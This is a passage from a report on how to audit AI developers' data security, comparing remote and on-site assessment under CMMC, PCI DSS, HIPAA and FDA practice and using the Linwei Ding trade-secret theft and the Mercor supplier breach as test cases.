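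The last two rows are not among the 18 objectives in MAD Security's account, probably for practical reasons. A contractor may have hundreds of employees working from home, who would object to inspections, and there may be no drives to destroy in the week of the visit. But an assessor who treats the 18 as a full list of physical objectives will judge both requirements on weak evidence without noticing.

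Whether a control must be checked on site also has little to do with how important it is. When the government asked which controls reduce risk most, the Cyber AB named multi-factor login, limits on staff access, monitoring of logs and prompt software updates. These are the best defences against the phishing and stolen passwords that most contractors face, and an assessor can check all of them fairly well over a shared screen. A developer worried about bribed staff or planted devices would have more reason to care about physical entry controls.

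### When card assessors may stay away

The PCI Security Standards Council writes the security rules for businesses that handle payment cards, and its main standard is PCI DSS. When the pandemic stopped many site visits, the Council's *Remote Assessment Guidelines and Procedures* (2021) set out what assessors could do instead. The Council also meant the guidelines for use after the pandemic, according to its *New Guidelines on Remote Assessments*. Version 1.0 still appears to be current, since an answer on the Council's website, *Are remote assessments permitted for PCI DSS?*, refers companies to it.

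The Council still expects a visit, though it may be short. It accepts remote work when travel is unsafe or a site is very hard to reach, when a company has no premises, or when the assessor needs only documents and interviews from a particular location. Its examples do not include saving travel costs. It considers a mix of remote and on-site work a good balance for many assessments, because assessors can usually read documents remotely with little loss but generally have to visit to observe a process or building.

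Before any testing, the assessor and the company carry out a feasibility analysis. They ask whether:

- they can protect the company's data during the assessment;
- the connection and cameras are good enough;
- the right staff are available, including someone to walk around the site;
- the company is operating as it normally does;
- the assessor understands the business well enough to know that nothing is missing from the scope;
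- the digital evidence is clear enough to verify.

The assessor and the company may conclude that they can complete all, part or none of the assessment remotely. They agree on this conclusion in writing, and the assessor includes a copy in the report. This gives the company a say in whether the assessor visits, which is a risk if it has something to hide. As a safeguard, the Council holds the assessor alone responsible for the result. A method that looked feasible in the plan may still produce evidence too poor to use.

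The trade publication The Green Sheet describes remote assessments in which an employee walks through the site with a live camera and administrators share their screens while the assessor watches them work. The guidelines advise assessors to study floor plans and network diagrams first. The employee chooses where to point the camera, but an assessor with an accurate floor plan can at least ask about a door that the tour skipped. The Council also warns that remote assessments usually need more preparation than on-site visits and can take longer, contrary to what many companies expect.

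Assessors have to judge whether the evidence is complete, correct, consistent and current. If a report comes from a system or employee other than the one agreed on, the assessor may need to check that nobody has altered it. To protect the evidence, the assessor and the company should agree in advance on recordings and screenshots, share files through a secure portal, and close the assessor's access afterwards. They also need a plan for deleting card numbers that a camera or screenshot captures by accident.

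A company should never switch off its security measures to make a remote test possible. If a remote test would break the company's own rules, the assessor has to do it on site. Some evidence is also too confidential to leave the premises.

Under the PCI Security Standards Council's rules, an assessor working remotely may conclude whether a company meets a requirement only with the same high level of confidence that a visit would have given. If confidence is medium or low, the assessor must report the testing as incomplete, and the requirement counts as non-compliant. An incomplete assessment fails if it covers a product or service that the Council lists on its website. For PCI DSS, the card brand or bank that receives the report decides what happens.

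There is also an addendum for describing the remote work, but the assessor may have to complete it only if the recipient asks. A recipient who wants to know which sites the assessor never entered may therefore need to request it.

An earlier visit can help in a few cases. The Council's example is a thick wall. If the assessor inspected it last time, interviews and records showing that nobody has changed it may be enough. The same reasoning would not work for an escort policy, which staff can stop following at any time.

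### Destroying retired drives

NIST SP 800-171 requires contractors to wipe or destroy drives that hold controlled information before discarding or reusing them. Businesses that store card data have a similar duty. Suppose a company paid a firm to shred the 60 drives it retired last year and now has ten more waiting in a locked cage.

The firm's certificates list 57 serial numbers. They show that the firm claimed to have destroyed those drives on certain dates, but not that anyone watched or that the person who signed them checked the numbers. They are still very useful to an assessor working only from documents, who can compare them with the company's record of 60 retired drives and ask about the missing three. If somebody removed a drive from a server without recording it, it will appear on neither list.

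Over live video, the assessor picks three of the ten drives waiting to be shredded and asks an employee to hold each serial number up to the camera. The employee then keeps each drive in view until it goes into the shredder. If the picture freezes for ten seconds on the way, the assessor has to restart the test with another drive. The test shows only that objects with the right labels were destroyed that day, because an employee could have moved a label to another drive beforehand. The assessor also cannot see what else is in the cage.

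When the assessor witnesses the destruction in person, she can take a drive from the cage herself, compare it with the server records and inspect the fragments afterwards. She can also count the other drives. If there are 12 instead of ten, she has found a gap in the records, and perhaps two of the missing three drives. But she sees only a few drives destroyed, by people who know she is there, and she still depends on the certificates for the 57 from last year. None of this evidence can rule out that someone copied a drive before it was shredded, which may be the bigger worry if the drive held model weights.

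Defence-contractor and payment-card assessments could treat the same evidence differently. In a CMMC self-assessment, the company's own staff decide whether the destruction certificates are good enough. An outside CMMC assessor might also accept them, together with the written procedure and an interview, because destruction is not among the 18 on-site objectives. Secure storage is one of those objectives, so the assessor would normally inspect the cage where drives are stored. The visit would then cover drives only until they leave to be shredded.

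A card assessor who needs to watch the process would normally have to visit the site. If travel is impossible, the assessor could use the video after a feasibility analysis, but only if it gives as much confidence as a visit. Otherwise the report has to say that the testing is incomplete. The card rules are better here because they require the assessor to acknowledge when a certificate or a poor video was not enough evidence. Under either set of rules, the company still has to explain the three missing drives.

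### Does the method encourage box-ticking?

Critics of CMMC say that it rewards paperwork. Some of the best evidence comes from the Cyber AB itself. While preparing for its own assessment, it wrote policies to match individual objectives, held exercises only because the assessors would expect them, and worded risk assessments to include the terms assessors look for. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wants the programme to rely less on assessments at a single point in time, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026).

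A published list of on-site checks could make this worse, because contractors can prepare for those 18 objectives just as agencies can for the IRS's published tests. Separate checks can also miss failures that matter in combination. An assessor going down a list might see an unescorted visitor, a door that doesn't fully close and a spare key near a cage as small lapses, even though together they let a stranger walk out with a drive.

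The main argument for recording how each control was checked is that it shows which conclusions rest on remote evidence. If an auditor calls the whole audit "hybrid", a reader cannot tell whether anyone looked at the storage cage. A separate entry for each control could show that the auditor inspected the cage in person but accepted the shredding without seeing it. The payment-card rules come closest to providing this detail. A CMMC certificate gives only a contractor's overall status, so a customer would need the detailed results to find out where the assessor went.

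This is a good argument for keeping such a record, but it does not really answer the critics. A company can tick boxes for a visiting auditor as easily as for a remote one, and the record only helps readers judge how much weight to give a tick. Companies tick boxes mostly because the list of objectives is predictable, and an auditor can counter this by reserving part of the visit for things not on the list.

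To use the method elsewhere, an auditor can start by asking what would make each objective false. For secure storage, it might be a drive on an open shelf. The auditor then considers whether that fact would show up in a document, log or video that the company does not fully control. If it would not, the objective has to be tested on site. Afterwards, the auditor records where the test took place, how much confidence it gave, and any planned visit that did not happen.

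The PCI Security Standards Council adds that assessors should consider the cumulative effect of remote testing across the whole assessment. For example, if the same employee carried the camera for the locks, the visitor desk and the drive cage, the report would list three separate results, but that employee could have compromised all of them by being dishonest.

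## Health-record desk audits and remote drug-plant inspections

The CMMC and payment-card rules depend on judgements about what an assessor can check remotely. Two US regulators have done enough remote reviews to test some of those judgements. The Office for Civil Rights, part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), audited 207 health organisations and contractors by reviewing documents they sent in. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began reviewing drug plants and other businesses remotely during the pandemic and still does.

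### What the desk audits checked

The 1996 Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) led to national rules on the privacy and security of health records and on telling patients about breaches. The rules apply to healthcare providers, health plans, data clearinghouses and the contractors that handle records for them. A 2009 law requires the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to audit these organizations periodically.

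In the first HIPAA audits, in 2011 and 2012, the accounting firm KPMG examined 115 organisations, usually spending three to five business days on site, according to Rinker's *HIPAA Privacy, Security and Breach Notification Audits* (2013). In 2016 and 2017, the HHS Office for Civil Rights tried desk audits instead, partly to see whether they were useful and cost-effective. Its *2016-2017 HIPAA Audits Industry Report* (2020) describes the process. The office drew 166 organisations at random from categories such as hospitals and pharmacies, and each had ten business days to upload the requested documents. Auditors compared these with a published protocol, invited comments on their draft findings, and rated each requirement from 1 (compliant) to 5 (no evidence of a serious attempt to comply).

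The office also asked the organisations to list their contractors, and randomly selected 41 contractors from those lists. It could not select contractors that the organisations had left off.

Of the 63 organisations that the office audited on security, only nine had an adequate risk analysis, which is a study of where electronic records are and what threatens them. Only four managed their risks adequately. Auditors learned a lot from the documents alone. Some organisations sent a template manual with no sign that anyone had adapted it, and some had planned to encrypt their records but never did. One small provider sent a poor risk analysis from 2010, a better one from 2013 and a thorough one from 2015, so the auditors could see five years of progress without visiting.

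However, the ratings depended on what the office received. Of the 56 organisations and contractors that responded to draft findings on risk analysis, 20 said they had misread the law or the request and had sent too little or nothing. A low rating could therefore result from a poor reply to the office's email as well as from poor security. An auditor could often clear this up by asking for the right document in person or on a call.

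The HHS Office of Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, evaluated the programme in *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* (November 2024). It found that the desk audits covered only eight of the 180 requirements in the Office for Civil Rights' protocol. Two of the eight were administrative security requirements, risk analysis and risk management. None were physical or technical safeguards, such as locks or access controls.

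No audit covered more than five of the eight requirements, and about half included no security check. The office checked 103 organisations on five privacy and breach requirements, and the other 63 on the two security requirements. It checked the 41 contractors on the same two security requirements and one more about breaches.

### Narrow scope or remote method?

The inspector general's result is weak evidence against remote auditing, because the office chose the narrow scope. It picked risk analysis and risk management because its earlier audits and investigations had found problems there. It could have checked many technical safeguards without a visit, as the IRS does when its reviewers watch scans over a shared screen. The desk audits were also unusually limited for remote reviews, since they relied almost entirely on documents. The table lists some questions they left open.

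| Question | Could a remote auditor answer it? |
|---|---|
| Does the record system refuse a user without permission? | Yes, by watching a test over a shared screen |
| Does the system log who opens each record? | Yes, by picking a date and watching staff retrieve the log |
| Do staff follow the written policy? | Partly, by interviewing them separately |
| Can a stranger walk up to the machines? | Partly, with floor plans and live video, though a visit is better |
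| Is there a forgotten drive in a cupboard? | Rarely |

A better remote audit would have dealt with the first two questions and made some progress on the next two. Only the drive clearly requires a site visit. The lack of technical checks was therefore a fault in the audit's scope, while the lack of physical checks probably had more to do with the audit being remote.

The office originally planned over 200 desk audits and a smaller number of comprehensive on-site audits. By June 2024 it had completed only the desk audits, and it told Congress that it had started no others because it lacked money. A hybrid audit planned in stages carries the same risk, because the site visits are easy to cut once the cheaper remote work is finished.

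Follow-up was poor too. The office found serious problems at more than 70 organisations but opened only three compliance reviews, and it did not require any organisation to fix the problems. It argued that the audits were voluntary and meant to help, and that organisations could choose to pay a penalty instead of correcting a problem. The HHS Office of Inspector General replied that paying a penalty does not remove the duty to comply. Site visits would not have solved the follow-up problem. The Inspector General reports that its recommendation to widen the scope of the audits is now closed as implemented, but that the one on correcting problems promptly was closed unimplemented on 15 July 2026.

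The inspector general's staff also worked remotely. They interviewed officials and read 30 of the 207 audit reports, all on hospitals and health systems. This was enough to judge the programme's scope and follow-up, but not to count the weaknesses that the desk audits had missed. The conclusion that the desk audits "most likely" overlooked hospitals without basic physical and technical protections is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one.

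HHS's Office for Civil Rights resumed its HIPAA audits in December 2024 after a seven-year gap, according to TechTarget's *How to prepare for OCR's HIPAA audit program*. HHS planned to review 50 organisations and contractors on the security rules most relevant to hacking and ransomware. Its announcement does not specify whether auditors will visit. After a recommendation from the Government Accountability Office, HHS is also surveying those it audited in 2016 and 2017 about whether the audits changed their behaviour. Their answers may show which advice they found useful, but self-reports cannot prove that security improved.

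### Comparing the two rounds of health audits

The two rounds offer a rough comparison of on-site and remote work, because both examined risk analysis.

| | 2011–2012 | 2016–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Documents, then a visit | Documents only |
| Audited | 115 organisations | 166 organisations and 41 contractors |
| How the office chose them | To cover a wide range of types and sizes | At random within categories |
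| Scope | All three HIPAA rules | Five requirements at most |
| No adequate risk analysis | 69 of 101 (68%) | 54 of 63 organisations (86%); 34 of 41 contractors (83%) |

The last row does not show that desk audits are better at finding failures, because the two rounds covered different mixes of organisations. Health plans did better than providers in the first round and made up a much larger share of it than of the second, where about nine in ten organisations were providers. Among first-round providers alone, 47 of 59 (80%) lacked an adequate risk analysis. The remaining gap between that figure and the second round's 86% is small enough to be chance, and the two rounds also used different rating methods.

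Risk analysis is also an easy subject to audit remotely, because the auditor judges a document whether on site or at a desk. Similar failure rates in desk and on-site audits would therefore not show that desk auditors can judge locks or staff behaviour as well as on-site auditors can.

The earlier audits ran into problems that would be hard to notice from documents alone. Rinker lists intentional misrepresentation to the auditors and organisations disavowing what their staff had said. He gives no numbers, so it is unclear how common these problems were or whether the auditors discovered them during visits. An auditor who never interviews staff can't compare their statements with the official account.

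Auditors who visited organisations still depended on what they were told. Six organisations claimed to hold no electronic health records, and the auditors did not run the security tests on them. An organisation could have avoided those tests entirely by making that claim falsely.

### What the FDA can do remotely

FDA's *Conducting Remote Regulatory Assessments* (2025) sets out the agency's current approach. In a remote regulatory assessment, FDA staff examine a business or its records entirely from a distance to check whether the business follows FDA rules. They may request records, hold calls, watch shared screens or follow live video of a plant at work. The June 2025 guidance is final but not legally binding.

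Some of these assessments are mandatory. Drug and device makers must send the FDA records that it would be entitled to inspect on site. Live video and screen sharing are voluntary, so a plant can refuse them or stop partway, and the FDA may then use other methods.

A remote assessment is generally not a legal inspection, because an inspection involves officials physically entering the premises. Food importers are an exception, because the FDA can inspect their records by requesting copies. At the end of an inspection, the FDA may issue a Form 483, its official list of the problems inspectors observed. It does not issue one after a remote assessment of a drug plant. If an inspection follows, inspectors must confirm any remote observation on site before they add it to the form.

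A remote assessment can still replace some visits. The FDA's *Alternative Tools* (2025), which covers plants named in applications to sell a drug, notes that the law lets the agency rely on requested records to meet the requirements of a pre-approval or routine surveillance inspection. The guidance does not cover inspections prompted by a suspected problem, or routine surveillance unconnected to an application. The FDA also intends to visit whenever it decides an inspection is necessary.

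The FDA lets remote specialists support an inspector on site, though it does not run a remote assessment and an inspection of the same plant at the same time. An AI auditor could similarly send one person to the server room and have a storage-systems specialist assist remotely.

Food Safety Magazine's *FDA Plans to Continue Remote Regulatory Assessments* reports that the FDA completed more than 1,470 domestic and 600 foreign assessments in two years. The agency credits the method with uncovering bad practices, which led to inspections, warning letters and import alerts. These examples show that remote staff can find real problems, but only an independent check of the same plants would show how many they missed.

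### The selection problem

As with the IRS's reviews, counts of findings are misleading if the regulator sends its inspectors to riskier sites, which the FDA has good reasons to do.

Under the FDA guidance on drug applications, a remote review is more suitable if inspectors have already visited the plant and seen similar operations there. Past problems, complex processes and new technology are reasons to consider an inspection. If a plant is subject to an FDA advisory action, the agency generally waits for a follow-up inspection before it uses remote tools to assess an application. The plants it reviews remotely will therefore tend to be safer even before the review.

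Suppose a regulator reviews 100 well-run plants remotely and inspects 100 troubled ones in person. Ten of the well-run plants and 40 of the troubled ones have a serious fault. Each method detects 80% of the faults in the plants it covers. The remote reviewers find eight and the inspectors find 32, so inspection looks four times as effective even though the methods are equally good.

The finding rate is the share of sites with a fault multiplied by the chance of detecting it. A rate of 8% could mean that 10% of sites had a fault and reviewers caught 80% of them, or that 16% had one and reviewers caught half, and the rate alone can't show which. Selection can also make remote reviews look more effective than they are, for example if a regulator uses them on troubled plants that inspectors cannot reach.

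Refusals also bias the results, since a plant with something to hide may decline the video tour. Comparing only plants with similar inspection records would help, but those records include only the faults that earlier inspectors noticed. A drug regulator's published finding rates are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how it chose the sites, how many there were and how many refused.

Figures from the pandemic might be less biased if travel bans kept inspectors away from safe and risky plants alike, but would be more biased if inspectors still travelled to the most worrying ones.

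### A study that would compare the methods fairly

To adapt the two-team test described for the IRS, researchers would choose AI developers' sites at random from a group that included some with poor records. At each site, a remote team and a visiting team would check the same list of controls in the same number of working hours. Neither team would see the other's results, and the company would not be told of any findings until both had finished, since it might otherwise repair a fault before the second team checked for it. The researchers would also vary which team went first.

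A third group would then check every reported fault, so that false alarms don't count in a method's favor. Suppose the remote team finds 30 real faults and the visiting team finds 40, with 20 on both lists, making 50 different faults in all. If the two teams' chances of noticing each fault are independent, the estimated total is 30 × 40 ÷ 20, or 60, so there are about ten faults that neither team found.

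The assumption of independence is doubtful in data security. A well-hidden copy of the model weights is hard for both teams to find, so the true number of missed faults would probably be higher than estimated. Researchers could get a firmer answer by planting some faults, with permission from senior management but without telling the staff who deal with the auditors. They might leave an unlisted drive with a dummy file in a rack, or give a test account access it should not have. They would then know how many of the planted faults each team had missed.

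The study would need many faults to give a clear result. In the example, the visiting team found 20 faults that the remote team missed, and the remote team found 10 that the visitors missed. Even if the methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in ten. The study should also report physical and technical faults separately, because the teams could tie overall even if the remote team was very good at finding faults in software settings but missed every open door.

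Because the FDA tends to confirm remote observations on site, it could get part of the answer with little extra work by recording how many of those observations inspectors confirmed and what else they found. However, inspectors who have read the remote results know where to look, and the plants they visit afterwards may be the most worrying ones. The records would therefore be better for measuring false alarms than missed problems.

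### Advance notice

Differences in advance notice can distort a comparison between remote and on-site audits. In the first round of HIPAA audits, organisations had 20 to 60 business days between the notification letter and the visit, while the auditors reviewed documents and planned the work. In the second round, organisations audited remotely had ten business days to answer the document request. A simple comparison of the two would therefore mix the effect of the visit with the effect of the longer notice.

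Rinker reports that some organisations used the time to write new policies, which they gave to auditors before training staff on them or putting them into practice. This is direct evidence that organisations produce paperwork for an audit, though Rinker's slides do not include a count. An auditor can guard against this by requesting older versions, as the HHS Office for Civil Rights did in 2016 when it asked for both current and earlier risk analyses. Interviews also help, because staff are unlikely to know a policy written just before the audit.

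The FDA's approach to drug applications gives companies less opportunity to prepare at the last minute. The agency expects every plant named in an application to be ready for inspection from the day the company files it, because it may inspect at any point in its assessment.

None of this measures how much more an unannounced visit would find. The study above could measure that if it had four groups: remote and on-site reviews, each with and without warning. Warning could make a large difference for stray copies of model weights, which an engineer can delete in minutes. A company with ten days' notice could remove every copy it knew about and leave the auditor only a deletion record, if it kept one.

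### Which results apply to AI developers

The problems with follow-up and missing on-site visits could easily recur in audits of AI developers, because they came from limited money and authority rather than anything specific to health records. A developer's auditor should secure funding for the on-site visit before starting the remote work, and agree in advance on what happens after a serious finding.

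The high failure rates probably do not carry over to large AI developers. More than half of the providers in the desk audits were individual or group practitioners, and in the earlier round the smallest organisations struggled most. A large AI developer can pay specialists to write an excellent risk analysis, so its documents are less likely to be missing and more likely to be good but ignored by engineers, which is harder to detect in a desk audit.

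The FDA prefers to use remote reviews for familiar plants, which resembles the payment-card example of the unchanged wall. This approach would suit the stable parts of an AI developer's security, such as a data centre's layout. But the FDA also looks for operations that are the same as those its inspectors saw before, or closely related to them. A new training cluster or a move to another cloud provider would fail that condition, even if the company had passed every earlier audit.

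A badly run drug plant can produce failed test results, faulty batches and customer complaints, all of which may appear in the records that the FDA requests. Theft of model weights may produce no such evidence, because copying the weights leaves the original intact and the model working normally. If the company did not log the copying, its records may look the same as they would have without the theft.

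## Two losses of AI secrets as tests of an audit

When a theft of AI secrets comes to light, auditors can ask what kind of review would have exposed the weakness beforehand. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, spent almost a year copying the company's designs for AI supercomputers to a personal account. In 2026, Mercor, an outside supplier of training data to AI developers, suffered a breach.

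### What Ding took

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its data centres, a job that gave him access to confidential information about them. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. He copied text from Google's files into Apple Notes on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them from Google's network.

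Prosecutors listed seven categories of stolen trade secrets, which covered Google's own AI chips, the machines built around those chips and around chips bought from other companies, the software that runs them, and a custom network card. The documents could help someone build a computer for training AI models, but prosecutors did not list model weights among them.

The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) put the government's count at more than 500 files. By the trial, the count had grown to 1,255 documents and an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News Service's *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors presented 105 of those documents as trade secrets.

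A Chinese start-up offered Ding a job as its chief technology officer in June 2022, and by May 2023 he had founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. He told Google about neither. The scheme fell apart at the end of 2023, and the superseding indictment gives these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 November 2023 | Ding presents Zhisuan to investors in Beijing |
| 2 December | While in China, he uploads more Google files to a second personal account |
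| 4, 6 and 8 December | Another employee scans Ding's badge at his Google office in the United States |
| 8 December | Ding tells a Google investigator that he kept the files as evidence of his work, and signs a statement that he has deleted every copy |
| 26 December | He resigns |
| 29 December | Google learns of the Beijing presentation, cuts off his access, finds the 2022–23 uploads and checks the entrance cameras |

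The employee told Google that Ding had asked for the scans to make it seem that Ding was in the office. Prosecutors described the employee at trial as one of Ding's former interns, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August but let the theft convictions stand. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Ding received a sentence of one day less than a year in prison, two years' supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison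 for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The United States has also sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

The espionage ruling affects what an auditor can learn from the case. In June, Chhabria had described "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex (2026). An employee who steals for his own start-up is closer to the industrial spies and disgruntled staff of RAND's SL3 than to the state operations of SL4 and SL5. Google's failure to stop him promptly is therefore weak evidence of how well it would defend against a foreign intelligence service.

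### The badge log

A remote auditor reading the badge log for early December 2023 would have wrongly assumed that Ding came in on Monday, Wednesday and Friday. Nobody had tampered with the log, but it recorded only where his badge was.

Comparing the log with other records might have exposed the conflict, and Google already had a system for such comparisons. It collected badge times, the internet addresses from which staff logged in, and records of their two-factor logins. If someone's badge and network connection were in different places, the system was supposed to send the security team an "Impossible Location Signal".

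Prosecutors did not say in the indictment whether Ding's badge scans set off this alert. The upload they described from that trip was on 2 December, two days before the first scan. If Ding stayed offline on the days of the scans, or connected through an American IP address, the system may have had nothing to compare. Travel records could show that an employee was away, but a company's booking system won't include a trip he paid for himself.

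Google also automatically limited network access for staff travelling to China, yet Ding uploaded files from its network while he was there. The limits may still have allowed uploads, or the system may have failed to detect where he was. An auditor could have investigated this remotely by asking an employee about to visit China to try uploading a harmless file.

An auditor would have been very unlikely to find Ding by sampling employees. If a company has 160,000 badge holders and the auditor checks 60 at random, the chance of picking one particular person is about one in 2,700. It makes more sense to test the alert by having an employee log in from abroad while a colleague, with permission, scans their badge at their usual office. The auditor then watches whether the security team receives a warning and how it responds. The auditor can run this test from anywhere.

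An on-site auditor can test the entrance by borrowing an employee's badge and trying to get in. If nobody objects, the auditor knows that one person can use another's badge and that the log is poor evidence of who was there. But many ordinary offices would probably fail this test. A company might reasonably accept the risk in a lobby and insist on stricter checks at the server room.

Camera footage may be more useful than the visit. Google's investigators settled the question by watching recordings of the entrance. An auditor could do the same over a shared screen, picking 20 badge scans at random and comparing the faces in the recordings with staff photographs. The auditor has to do this before the company deletes its footage. Google still had the recording of the first scan 25 days later, but a yearly audit could easily come too late.

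None of these tests would have prevented the main theft. The badge scans described in the indictment took place seven months after the long run of uploads ended, when more than 1,000 files were already in Ding's account. Stricter checks at the entrance might have revealed his absence sooner and led someone to ask what he was doing in China.

### A year of slow copying

A site visit alone would almost certainly have missed Ding's copying. An auditor visiting his office in 2022 would have seen an engineer typing on a laptop. The government's total works out at about 25 documents a week, and he copied them without forcing a door, planting a device or using an unlisted machine.

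An auditor would have had a better chance with the logs. Google recorded file transfers to outside storage services, and when it searched Ding's activity history on 29 December 2023, it found uploads going back 19 months. A remote auditor with access to those records could have asked which employees had sent the most files to personal accounts in a given quarter and whether anyone had looked into those transfers.

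Ding might still have gone unnoticed. He uploaded the documents to a personal account on Google Cloud, whose systems Google's own engineers work on, so his uploads may have been harder to pick out than transfers to a competitor's service. Uploading about 25 documents a week may also not have stood out among so many staff.

Ding's copying method also made automatic detection harder. A Google security manager testified that cutting and pasting had removed information identifying the company as the author (Eslinger, 2026, *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told*). The Justice Department alleged that the method evaded software Google used to monitor certain transfers leaving its network (TechTarget, *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets*).

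An auditor can test for this weakness with a dummy document marked confidential. An engineer tries to upload it to a personal account in three forms: the original file, a renamed copy, and a PDF made from pasted text. If the software catches only the first two, it probably depends on labels inside the file and does not recognise the text. The auditor can watch the test over a shared screen in an afternoon.

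Prosecutors and the defence disagreed about how tightly Google had restricted the documents. According to the indictment, only staff whose work related to the trade secrets could open them. Ding's lawyers told the jury that more than 160,000 people could open many of the 105 documents and that some carried no confidentiality notice, as Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports. The jury convicted him anyway, but the law requires only "reasonable measures" to protect a trade secret, and measures that satisfy a court could still be too weak to stop a determined insider.

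An auditor could have checked the disputed point directly by choosing ten sensitive documents and using the system to list every account that could open each one. If far too many accounts had access, that would have been a finding even if nothing had been stolen. Tighter access limits would have kept Ding from opening documents he did not need for his job, though it is unclear how many of the 1,255 those were.

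The Ding case is good evidence about how an insider can take know-how, but weaker evidence about how one would take model weights, because weights are so much larger. Ding's 14,000 pages would fit on a memory stick, and a limit on outgoing data designed for weights would probably have let them through. An insider also couldn't steal weights by pasting them into a note-taking app.

### The signed statement

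Google noticed the smaller upload of 2 December, and an investigator spoke to Ding within six days. In a signed statement, Ding said, "I have permanently deleted and/or destroyed all copies of such information". He did not mention the earlier files, and Google found them only three weeks later, after learning about his presentation in Beijing.

Ding downloaded the stolen trade secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He must therefore have done so within those three weeks, after signing the statement. The download went from a personal account to a personal machine, so his employer had much less chance of seeing it.

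The activity history that exposed Ding on 29 December must already have existed on 8 December. Prosecutors did not say in the indictment how far back the investigator looked at first. The investigator may have checked only the recent upload, or a wider search may have been under way and taken time. Either way, Ding's statement was even weaker evidence than a shredding firm's certificate, because it came from the person under suspicion.

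An auditor can check how a company handles such cases by reviewing ten closed investigations into staff who sent files outside. For each one, the auditor asks what investigators did besides question the employee, such as whether they searched a year of activity or only a week, and whether they confirmed the deletion or just filed the signed form. The work is remote and fairly cheap, and it doesn't require guessing which app a thief might use.

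This is probably the most useful test from the Ding case, since security audits ordinarily review past incidents. But it would have helped Google only if an auditor had done it before December 2023 and earlier investigations had the same weakness.

### Training data held by a supplier

The breach at Mercor concerns a different boundary, the one between a developer and its supplier. A developer cannot directly protect its supplier's copy of a dataset, however well it guards its own.

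A dataset can exist in many copies, as an invented example shows. A developer pays a supplier for 10,000 model answers to medical questions. The supplier hires 300 freelance doctors, who write the answers on their own laptops, and a second firm checks a sample. The supplier delivers the dataset and keeps a backup in case of complaints.

| Material | Who holds it | What an auditor would find at the developer's premises |
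|---|---|---|
| Finished dataset | Developer | The files, their protections and the access log |
| Backup of the dataset | Supplier | A contract clause about storage, and perhaps a deletion certificate |
| Drafts | Freelance doctors | Probably nothing |
| Sample for checking | Second firm | Nothing, unless the contract names the firm |
| Writing instructions | Supplier and freelancers | The developer's own copy |

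The instructions may be as sensitive as the answers, because they can reveal what the developer wants its next model to do better. Everyone who writes for the project also needs to receive them. The supplier may also hold those freelancers' personal details, which a developer's data inventory could easily leave out.

An auditor could spend a month at the developer's offices, inspect every lock and server, and still examine only the first row properly. More site visits there would not help. The auditor needs access to the supplier, and the developer has to secure that access in the contract before it sends any instructions. The IRS similarly requires agencies to inspect their contractors.

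A remote audit may be better for a supplier whose staff work from home and whose files are in the cloud. The auditor can pick a dataset and watch the supplier list every account that can open it, then choose three freelancers who have left the project and check that their logins no longer work. An outside scan can check for folders that anyone with the link can open. A tour of the head office would reveal little of this, though a visit is worthwhile if the supplier has secure rooms for confidential projects.

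The right test also depends on how data might leak. If the danger is stolen passwords, the auditor should check multi-factor login. If it is compromised outside software, the auditor needs a list of the programs that can reach customers' data and evidence that the supplier can quickly cut them off. If freelancers might copy the data, the supplier faces much the same problem as Google did, with less control over the laptops. These are general possibilities, not a reconstruction of the Mercor breach. Anyone who claims that an audit would have prevented that breach has to show that the audit would have covered the route the data took out.

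Suppliers may also work for several competing developers, so one breach can affect all of them. If each customer sent its own auditor, the supplier would have to answer the same questions many times, and each auditor might see a rival's projects. A single auditor reporting to all the customers would avoid much of this. That auditor should check that staff on one customer's project cannot open another's files.

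A developer can also make leaks easier to trace by putting a few made-up details, different for each supplier, into its instructions. If one of these details turns up in a leaked document, the developer knows which supplier's version leaked. Unlike a confidentiality label, a false detail survives being pasted into another program. But it helps only after a loss, and only if the developer sees the leaked material.

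### The problem of hindsight

Without the hindsight of the Ding case, an auditor in early 2022 would have had to consider Apple Notes alongside email, printers, memory sticks, photographs of a screen, private code stores and many other ways to take data out. Suppose the auditor could think of 40 routes, including Apple Notes, and had time to test eight, chosen at random. The chance of testing Apple Notes would be 20%. If that test revealed the weakness three times out of four, the chance of finding it would be 15%.

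The company would also have to fix the fault in time. If Google had received a critical finding in September 2022 and taken the three months the IRS allows, Ding could have kept uploading until December. An audit might have reduced the loss but not prevented it.

Auditors can improve these odds by testing what the different routes have in common. They can use the three versions of the dummy document to check whether the software recognises confidential text once its label is gone, which matters for email and code stores as well as personal cloud accounts. Photographs would still escape detection, since the software never processes them.

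A weakness found after a theft did not necessarily cause it. If nine out of ten offices would let a visitor in on a borrowed badge, failing that test is weak evidence that a company is about to lose its secrets. The weakness may still be worth fixing, but finding it would not have led an auditor to Ding.

Researchers could measure how much hindsight matters. They would describe a company's controls as they stood before a theft, remove the names, and ask experienced auditors to choose their tests within a fixed budget. Some descriptions should come from companies with no known theft, so the auditors could not assume there was one to find. Ding's method is now too well known, so the researchers would need cases that have not been in the news.

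## Checking Anthropic's protections for model weights

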